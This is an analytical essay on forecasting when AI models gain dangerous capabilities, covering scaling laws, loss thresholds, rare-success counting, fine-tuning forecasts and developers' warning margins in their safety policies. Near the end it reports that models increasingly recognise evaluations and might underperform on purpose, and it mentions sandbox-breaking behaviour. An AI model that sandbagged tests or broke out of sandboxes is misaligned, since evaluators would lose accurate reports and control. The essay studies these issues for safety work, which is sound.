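Suppose a developer's small models fit the scaling law L = 1.6 + 0.8 × C^(−0.1), with C in units of 10²¹ operations. On a test with four answer choices, models score 25%, which is chance, until their loss falls to 2.20 nats. Every further fall of 0.01 nats adds 5 percentage points. The developer plans a model with C = 42.4, so the expected loss is 2.15 nats and the expected accuracy is 50%. (All these figures are invented.)

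| Error in the forecast | Actual accuracy of the planned model | Compute actually needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Loss is 0.03 nats higher than expected | 35% | 7.4 × 10²² |
| Scores start to rise at 2.18 nats, not 2.20 | 40% | 6.1 × 10²² |
| Both of these | 25% | 11.0 × 10²² |
| Both, in the opposite direction | 75% | 1.8 × 10²² |

An error of 0.03 nats is only 1.4% of the loss. Combined with a small error in locating the turning point, it leaves predicted accuracy anywhere between chance and 75%, and estimates of the compute needed to reach the standard vary sixfold.

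Accuracy is hard to forecast here because a small change in loss produces a large change in accuracy. The compute needed to reach 50% accuracy is also hard to forecast, because loss falls so slowly that closing a small gap takes a lot of extra training. If accuracy changed more gradually with loss, the errors in forecasting it would shrink, but it would be no easier to predict when the model reaches 50%.

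### How well each step works

Recent evidence on the scaling law is fairly encouraging for short extrapolations. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The result depended mainly on how carefully they tuned the training settings. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law, but with 256 they got an accurate one. The test model was about 8 times the size of the largest model in the fit, or about 60 times the compute if the training data grows in proportion to model size.

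The team fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fits agreed near the data, but their forecasts diverged further out, and they gave very different values for the irreducible loss. In the invented example, an error of 0.03 nats in that constant alone would shift the accuracy forecast by 15 points.

Predicting task scores from loss is less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple curve as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend.

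The 39% figure describes the shapes of curves, not the success rate of forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that most such fits fail to extrapolate, which is a stronger claim than the study tested. The share would probably also differ for other models. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but improved smoothly in another that used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a reading test, a trend was visible only in the experiments whose models covered a wider range of losses.

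The text used to measure loss also matters. When Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text changed which dataset looked better for answering questions in conversation.

### Loss thresholds

In the study of 12 tasks, scores on eight improved steadily from the start. On the other four, models stayed near chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were two sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and two versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Loss and GSM8K scores had a rank correlation of −0.975, even though the early scores did not predict the rise.

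If a developer knows the threshold η, a scaling law gives the model size at which a capability should start to appear. With a fixed amount of training data and L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, loss reaches η at

N = N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/α).

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, suggests that developers could anticipate when capabilities such as strategic planning will appear during a training run if future research can reliably identify the loss thresholds at which they tend to emerge. Identifying these thresholds is difficult because someone has to find them before any model crosses them.

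The reported threshold of 2.2 came from three large models that had already crossed it. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, all of which stayed close to chance on the four tasks. Someone with only the small models could have concluded that any threshold must lie below the lowest loss they had reached, but not where it was or whether it existed. The paper similarly concludes that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict all the abilities of models with lower loss.

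A known loss threshold can still help forecast the same capability in another model trained on the same data, but not a capability that no model has yet shown. The threshold also doesn't carry over directly to new training data or a new tokenizer, since either one changes what a loss of 2.2 means.

Many other forecasting studies have the same weakness. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, object that earlier methods usually fit an S-shaped curve to data that includes models past the threshold where performance starts to rise. Such a fit can predict how the rise will continue, but the forecaster already knows it has begun.

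Wu and Lo instead fitted their curves only to models below the threshold. They tested 56 models and sorted the questions by difficulty. As models grew, their answers to easy questions first improved and then got worse, while their answers to hard questions first got worse and then improved. The two trends roughly cancelled out, so the total score stayed flat. On one hard question, about where heat "doesn't" flow from, small models gave an average probability of 18% to the right answer and 29% to the answer that would have been right without the negation.

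To make a forecast, Wu and Lo extended the curves for easy and hard questions separately, averaged them and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, while an S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models did not.

This is better evidence of foresight than a fit that includes successful models, but it still relies on hindsight. Wu and Lo picked the threshold by hand from the accuracy curve, so they needed the larger models' results to decide which models counted as small. They also chose the type of curve for each group after seeing the scores. A U-shaped curve always ends in a rise, so the method would need testing on tasks where scores stayed flat.

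### Counting very rare successes

A forecaster may not need to wait for test scores to rise above zero if small models already succeed occasionally. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models answer the same question up to 100,000 times, with random variation, stopping at the first correct answer. If the first success comes on attempt K, the estimated success rate is 1/K. An ordinary test would usually give zero both to a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and to one that never succeeds.

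Hu and colleagues derived a formula for how this rate should grow. It multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, as in the earlier example of five-digit answers, but writes each one as e raised to minus the loss on that token. If all these losses shrink towards zero as the same power of model size N, then

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α)).

Two measured rates are enough to fix c and α. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds 0.1% of the time and one with 1 billion succeeds 5% of the time. The formula then predicts 27% at 10 billion parameters and 57% at 100 billion. (These figures are also invented.)

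Hu and colleagues tested the approach on two series of models trained on different mixtures of data. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rates of one with 2.4 billion.

| Task | Actual rate | Forecast from one curve for the whole test | Forecast from a curve for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
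| Reasoning about dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline result, an error of 0.05% on the first programming task, is the best of its eight forecasts. The other seven missed by between 1.7% and 21% of the actual rate. These are still good forecasts for such low success rates, but they extend only a short way beyond the smaller models. Hu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the size, and the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the second largest. The largest model also still failed on at least 94% of attempts at every task, so the experiment did not test whether the formula can predict when a model will reach a 50% success rate.

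The method also needs tasks on which a guess almost never succeeds, so it doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where random guessing soon produces the right answer. For the film task, Hu and colleagues removed titles that are common words, such as "It", because a model might produce them by chance.

A more serious problem appeared on eight tasks in which models had to learn an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula allows. A forecast from the early part of such a curve would be too low, so it would predict the capability too late, which is worse for a safety warning than predicting it too early. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

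Hu and colleagues could fit the faster growth afterwards by assuming that a model contains two mechanisms for the task and increasingly relies on the better one, but they did not use this assumption to make a forecast. They also proved that needing several reasoning steps cannot explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula, the easy steps improve first and the hardest step then limits performance on the whole task, so growth slows.

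### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, made forecasts from models that were still close to chance. They noticed that models fine-tuned on a task begin to improve at a higher loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moves this point further towards weaker models. Their method works backwards from that pattern:

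1. Take checkpoints of a small model that all score near chance when prompted in the ordinary way.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, D.
3. For each D, estimate the loss E at which scores start to rise, using score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.
4. Fit the curve E = k × (log D)^α + C, and extend it down to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

In practice, they estimated the last two steps together. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, then compared the forecast with the point at which models from the same family, including ones with 7 and 13 billion parameters, began to improve. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true value.

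Snell and colleagues tested how far ahead the method works by removing the later checkpoints and repeating the forecast. They compared the compute behind the earliest successful forecast with the compute behind the first checkpoint that had begun to improve.

| Task | Distance ahead in compute |
|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
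| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

These distances are best cases. A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 nats, and on GSM8K a failed forecast lay between two successful ones. A developer making a live forecast would not know whether it would succeed.

A tolerance of 0.1 nats can also cover a wide range of model sizes. In a separate experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast when Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming problems on which even the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.16%. They put the threshold about 0.15 nats below that model's loss, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Under that scaling law, an error of 0.1 nats could mean a nearly threefold difference in size. Nobody can check the forecast, because Meta did not train a larger LLaMA 2.

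The method predicts when a model will begin to beat chance, which may be long before it reaches 50%. Snell and colleagues also chose four tasks that larger models in the same family had already begun to learn. The formula gives a threshold for any task, so these tests don't measure how often it produces false alarms.

A developer would also need to train a model on examples of the capability, often a few hundred. For a dangerous capability, that means building a weak version of it in order to forecast it. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out a capability the model already has or makes the capability form sooner.

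Forecasts can reach much further once smaller models have begun to succeed. Snell and colleagues predicted capabilities in models trained with up to about 4 times more compute. They contrast this with the 1,000 times that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, where smaller models already showed the capabilities being predicted.

### Ranking candidates and predicting scores

Developers often only need to know which of several options will turn out best, and small models have been more successful at predicting this. Patel and colleagues run a model over an expert-written solution and record, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely tokens. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the next token well when given the expert's earlier steps. Combining several such measurements with different ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics, all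 based on the model's output probabilities rather than its internal activations.

Patel and colleagues used these metrics to rank 18 models on six difficult reasoning tests. They chose a weighted combination of the metrics using four of the tests, scored it on the other two, and repeated this for every possible pair of held-out tests. The average rank correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. However, they fitted the weights on a random 60% of the models and then ranked all 18, so most of the models in each ranking had also been used to fit the weights.

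They also ranked 25 training datasets by how well a model with 1 billion parameters would perform after training on each. One metric, measured on models with 4 million parameters, ordered more than 85% of the dataset pairs correctly using about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute. Testing small models directly took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as this to match that accuracy.

Ranking is easier partly because some errors affect every candidate equally. In the invented example, misplacing the turning point by 0.02 nats would change every forecast above it by 10 points and leave the order intact. A developer could then choose the best dataset and still be badly wrong about what the resulting model can do.

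The ranking of two designs can also change as predictions extend to larger models. *Small-Scale Experiments* compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its activations within a stable range. One design was better at the sizes tested, but the predicted winner at larger sizes depended on whether both designs were assumed to have the same irreducible loss. The paper recommends small experiments for improving a model's design while its training data stays fixed, but doesn't claim that they can predict its capabilities.

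Patel and colleagues also tried to predict the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, at training step 1.4 million. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps, so they were predicting a point about 18 times as far into training. Across ten multiple-choice tests, predictions from the proxy metrics were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for compute.

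The predictors' errors varied widely from test to test, which the average doesn't show. The proxy metric was the most accurate of the three predictors on five of the ten tests. On HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, the proxy metric was off by 0.3 points and loss by 9.4. On a set of easy science questions, the proxy metric was off by 4.9 points and loss by 0.1.

The 18-fold distance may also overstate the notice a developer would get. As described, the test fits a curve from each predictor, loss or the proxy metric, to accuracy, then applies it to the predictor's measured value at the final checkpoint. A live forecast would have to predict that value too. Patel and colleagues tested that step separately on six reasoning tests, over about a 4-fold increase in compute, with an average error of 3% of the metric's range during training. They did not test the two steps together over the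 full distance, and all the evidence on pretraining comes from a single run.

A forecast of the final score also doesn't give the date when the model will meet a standard. Suppose accuracy rises 2 points each time compute doubles. A forecast error of 2.4 points then corresponds to 1.2 doublings of compute, so the model could reach the standard with less than half the expected compute, or need more than twice as much.

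## Warning margins in AI developers' evaluations

A forecast that may be off by a doubling of compute is a poor guide to when safeguards must be ready. The companies that train the largest models usually define a level of capability they would consider dangerous and test their models against it, rather than trying to predict when a model will reach it. They sometimes also set a lower alert level to give themselves time to act. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 developers' policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that most of the policies define thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

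### How three developers try to get notice

Google DeepMind has the most explicit alert. In May, Google DeepMind (2024) announced "early warning evaluations", which it would run often enough to get notice before a model reached a Critical Capability Level, the point at which the model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In version 1.0 of its framework, the company promised a safety buffer wide enough to cover the gap between rounds of testing. In version 2.0 (February 2025), it added a specific "alert threshold" and said it would, where appropriate, assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training.

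Google DeepMind (2025) kept the early warning evaluations in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated September, and described applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

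The first version of Anthropic's policy (September 2023) included a sixfold buffer, measured in scaling, between the models it had tested and the dangerous level. Version 2.0 (October 2024) replaced this buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's performance. The new version called for a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) or every six months of improvements made after the main training run. The earlier interval was three months, and Anthropic found that it had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing.

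Anthropic explained why the buffer had failed on its page of policy updates, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It admitted that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as chain-of-thought prompting or picking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

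Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also analyses a model separately when it releases one that is significantly more capable than those already covered, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

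The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A High finding can therefore give early warning of Critical, provided that no model passes both levels between two tests. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to publishing its findings with each frontier release. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

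These policies contain four ways of getting notice.

| Method | Example | Nowcast or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Alert below the dangerous level | Google DeepMind's alert threshold; OpenAI's High level | Nowcast, until someone adds a rate of progress |
| Easier component tasks | Anthropic's checkpoint for autonomy (2024) | Nowcast of one part |
| Repeated testing | Anthropic's interval of 4 times the compute or six months (2024) | Nowcast |
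| Judgement about future models | Google DeepMind's likelihood assessments; Anthropic's "observe or expect" rule for AI research | Forecast |

The autonomy checkpoint replaced an earlier threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help. Reaching the checkpoint prompts more tests and faster work on safeguards. One benchmark for the checkpoint was a set of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model that can do these tasks may still be unable to run a long project alone, so the checkpoint gives early warning only if the remaining skills take a while to develop. Similarly, the previous-token head in Howe's experiments gave early warning only if the rest of the capability took a while to develop.

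None of the three developers appears to base a capability alert on an internal signal. Anthropic plans to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its alignment assessments. But those assessments concern how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users, and do not estimate when it will gain a new ability.

### The arithmetic of a margin

If capability rises steadily, the notice from an alert is

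notice = (danger level − alert level) / rate of progress.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous at 70 points on some test, sets the alert at 50, and sees its models improve by 4 points a month. The alert gives 5 months' notice (20 points ÷ 4 points a month).

Two things can shorten this further. The developer may have missed an elicitation method, so that someone with a better prompt gets e more points from the same model. And the model may pass the alert level just after a test, in which case nobody notices until the next one. In the worst case,

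notice = (danger level − alert level − e) / rate − time between tests.

| Situation | Notice with constant testing | Worst case with a test every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 5 months | 2 months |
| Progress is twice as fast | 2.5 months | −0.5 months |
| A missed method adds 12 points | 2 months | −1 month |
| Both | 1 month | −2 months |

A negative figure means that the alert came too late. Lowering the alert threshold to 30 points would leave a margin of half a month even in the last row, but it would also cause more false alarms.

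Anthropic's old margin was a ratio of compute, so converting it to time requires logarithms. Anthropic's illustration of a doubled rate of progress starts from a baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts log 6 / log 9 = 0.82 years, or about 10 months. If a model passes the alert level just after a test and the next test comes after a fourfold increase in effective compute, nearly 8 months later, about 2 months of the buffer remain.

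If the rate doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, and the 2 months would shrink to about 1. Unlike a calendar interval, an interval defined by compute at least gets shorter in months when progress speeds up. In six months at the doubled rate, effective compute would grow ninefold, which is more than the whole buffer.

A single training run can also use up the margin. If a developer trains its next model with ten times the effective compute and tests only the finished version, the model will have exceeded a sixfold buffer before its first test. Testing checkpoints during the run would help, and an internal signal that appears before the capability does would be most useful there.

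### When the rate itself changes

The formula needs a rate of progress, and developers have had trouble measuring theirs. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic at first treated the leap as a one-time jump in its capabilities index, which combines results from many tests. By November, it had concluded that a change of slope fit the scores better than a jump, according to the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

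In the invented example, a one-time jump of 8 points takes two months off the developer's margin once, while a doubling of the slope halves every margin from then on. The two look the same when the first surprising model arrives, because either would put a single point above the old trend. The developer can tell them apart only after later models arrive. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), places one of these later models, July's Claude Opus 5, on the newer, higher trend line.

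Anthropic acknowledged to investors in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it had in the past not identified a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

Even the current rate of progress is uncertain. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if progress doubles, or if Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly involve AI doing the research. Anthropic judged that its use of Mythos 5.2 did not double the pace. Mowshowitz disagrees, citing an estimate of 1.88 times with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits, the estimate was 2 or more, so the data don't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Dividing the invented 5-month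 margin by the ends of that interval gives 2.2 to 3.1 months.

Google DeepMind reported steadier progress in October 2026. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, says the company tracks its Gemini models with an index built from 92 tests. The index measures what models do, so it is not an internal signal. It had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its research overall.

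That is a reasonable reading, but a few months of data could easily miss a real change. If the index really has sped up by the measured 30%, a margin of 5 months has shrunk to 3.9. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, also scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. That explanation may help to predict the model after next, but it doesn't restore any warning time for Argon, because a score above the trend shortens the margin by the same amount whatever the cause.

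### What a score near zero reveals about the time left

When the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

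Observers could tell from the March score that models could not yet do these tasks, but they could tell almost nothing about how long that would last. They knew how far the score was from a standard of, say, 70%, but not how fast it would rise, because scores at the bottom of a scale barely move. Suppose a forecaster had seen scores rise from 0.2% to 0.6% over four months (these figures are also invented). At that rate of 0.1 points a month, models would have needed about 58 years to reach 70%, but they took eight months.

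The two November scores also show how much the setup can matter. Scores on the standard setup rose by an average of about 8.7 points a month over those eight months, though the real rise was surely less even. At that average rate, the 29.7-point gap between the setups equals over three months of progress. An evaluator who used only the standard setup would have underestimated what the model could do by a margin similar in size to the 20 points in the invented example.

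ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test a dangerous capability, and developers may work harder on a famous benchmark than on the skills that worry safety teams, so it is weak evidence of how fast dangerous capabilities will arrive. It is much stronger evidence that a score near zero shouldn't be treated as a wide margin. Counting rare successes, as Hu and colleagues did, or fine-tuning the model would have been more informative.

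When models already score close to the maximum on a test, the test has the opposite problem, because it can't measure further progress. Mowshowitz complained in July that Anthropic's autonomy evaluations were fully saturated, leaving the company to rely on impressions. Anthropic had written in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

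### The biology threshold for Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon. The evidence included an exercise in which experts worked on difficult scientific scenarios with the model's help and graders scored their reports.

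The results, as Mowshowitz quotes them, point in different directions:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
- In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model.
- No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
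- The model still overestimated how novel small variations on existing work were.

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision and thought it unlikely that this modest improvement had taken the model past the threshold. But Mowshowitz wrote that a step change will come at some point, and added, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." Mowshowitz also asked which results would have been high enough to trigger the threshold.

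Without an answer to that question, nobody can calculate a margin. The saving in working time rose by 79% from one model to the next, which gives a rough rate of progress, but there is no danger level to measure the distance to. The feasibility scores, which have a maximum of 10, may be less reassuring than they look. If a plan stays infeasible until the model overcomes the last few obstacles and then becomes feasible all at once, they may resemble the early ARC-AGI-3 scores. The published judgement is best read as a nowcast that this model is below the threshold, and it gives little idea of how many models away the threshold is.

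Low scores could also understate a model's capabilities if it did worse on purpose when it suspected a test. This would affect the margin in the same way as a missed elicitation method. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than recent earlier Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, and uses interpretability research, among other evidence, to compensate. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Argon also recognises tests much more often than its predecessors, and that the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed.

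A developer that can't measure its warning margin can still gain time by treating a threshold as crossed when tests fail to rule it out, or by slowing down. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause gives more time to build safeguards for the public, but does less to address risks from a model that the company already uses internally.

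### Published forecasts and their record

No developer seems to have published a forecast of a dangerous capability before training a model and then scored that forecast in public. OpenAI (2023) already included forecasting risks among the aims of its first Preparedness Framework, alongside tracking and evaluating them. Google DeepMind's likelihood assessments and Anthropic's informal scaling estimates could be scored, but neither company appears to have released a series of them with the outcomes.

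The nearest precedent is OpenAI's forecast of how well GPT-4 would solve programming problems, an ordinary skill. The forecast was accurate, but OpenAI published it together with the result, so outsiders could not check whether there had been other, less successful forecasts.

Anthropic's "observe or expect" rule has produced something closer to a public forecast. An earlier version of its S-1 stated that the company might soon reach its threshold for AI research, though no current model had, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. This is a claim about the future of a fairly precisely defined quantity, but the passage Mowshowitz quotes gives no date or probability,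 so it would be hard to say when the forecast had failed.

Other forecasts have dates but predict vaguely defined events. iXBT describes an October 2026 report by the firm Gladstone AI in which staff at all three companies expected full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors, to begin within 3 to 12 months. October 2027 will be a fair time to check this forecast, provided that people have agreed by then on what counts as "full".

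Such forecasts are simple to score once they have a probability, a deadline and a defined event. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). If an alert goes off, a developer that gave it a 20% chance scores 0.64, and one that gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. A company that releases four major models a year and tracks five capabilities could collect 20 scored forecasts a year. These would not be independent, since one unexpectedly strong model could make all five of its forecasts wrong, but they would begin to show whether the company's forecasts are accurate enough to use in setting a margin.
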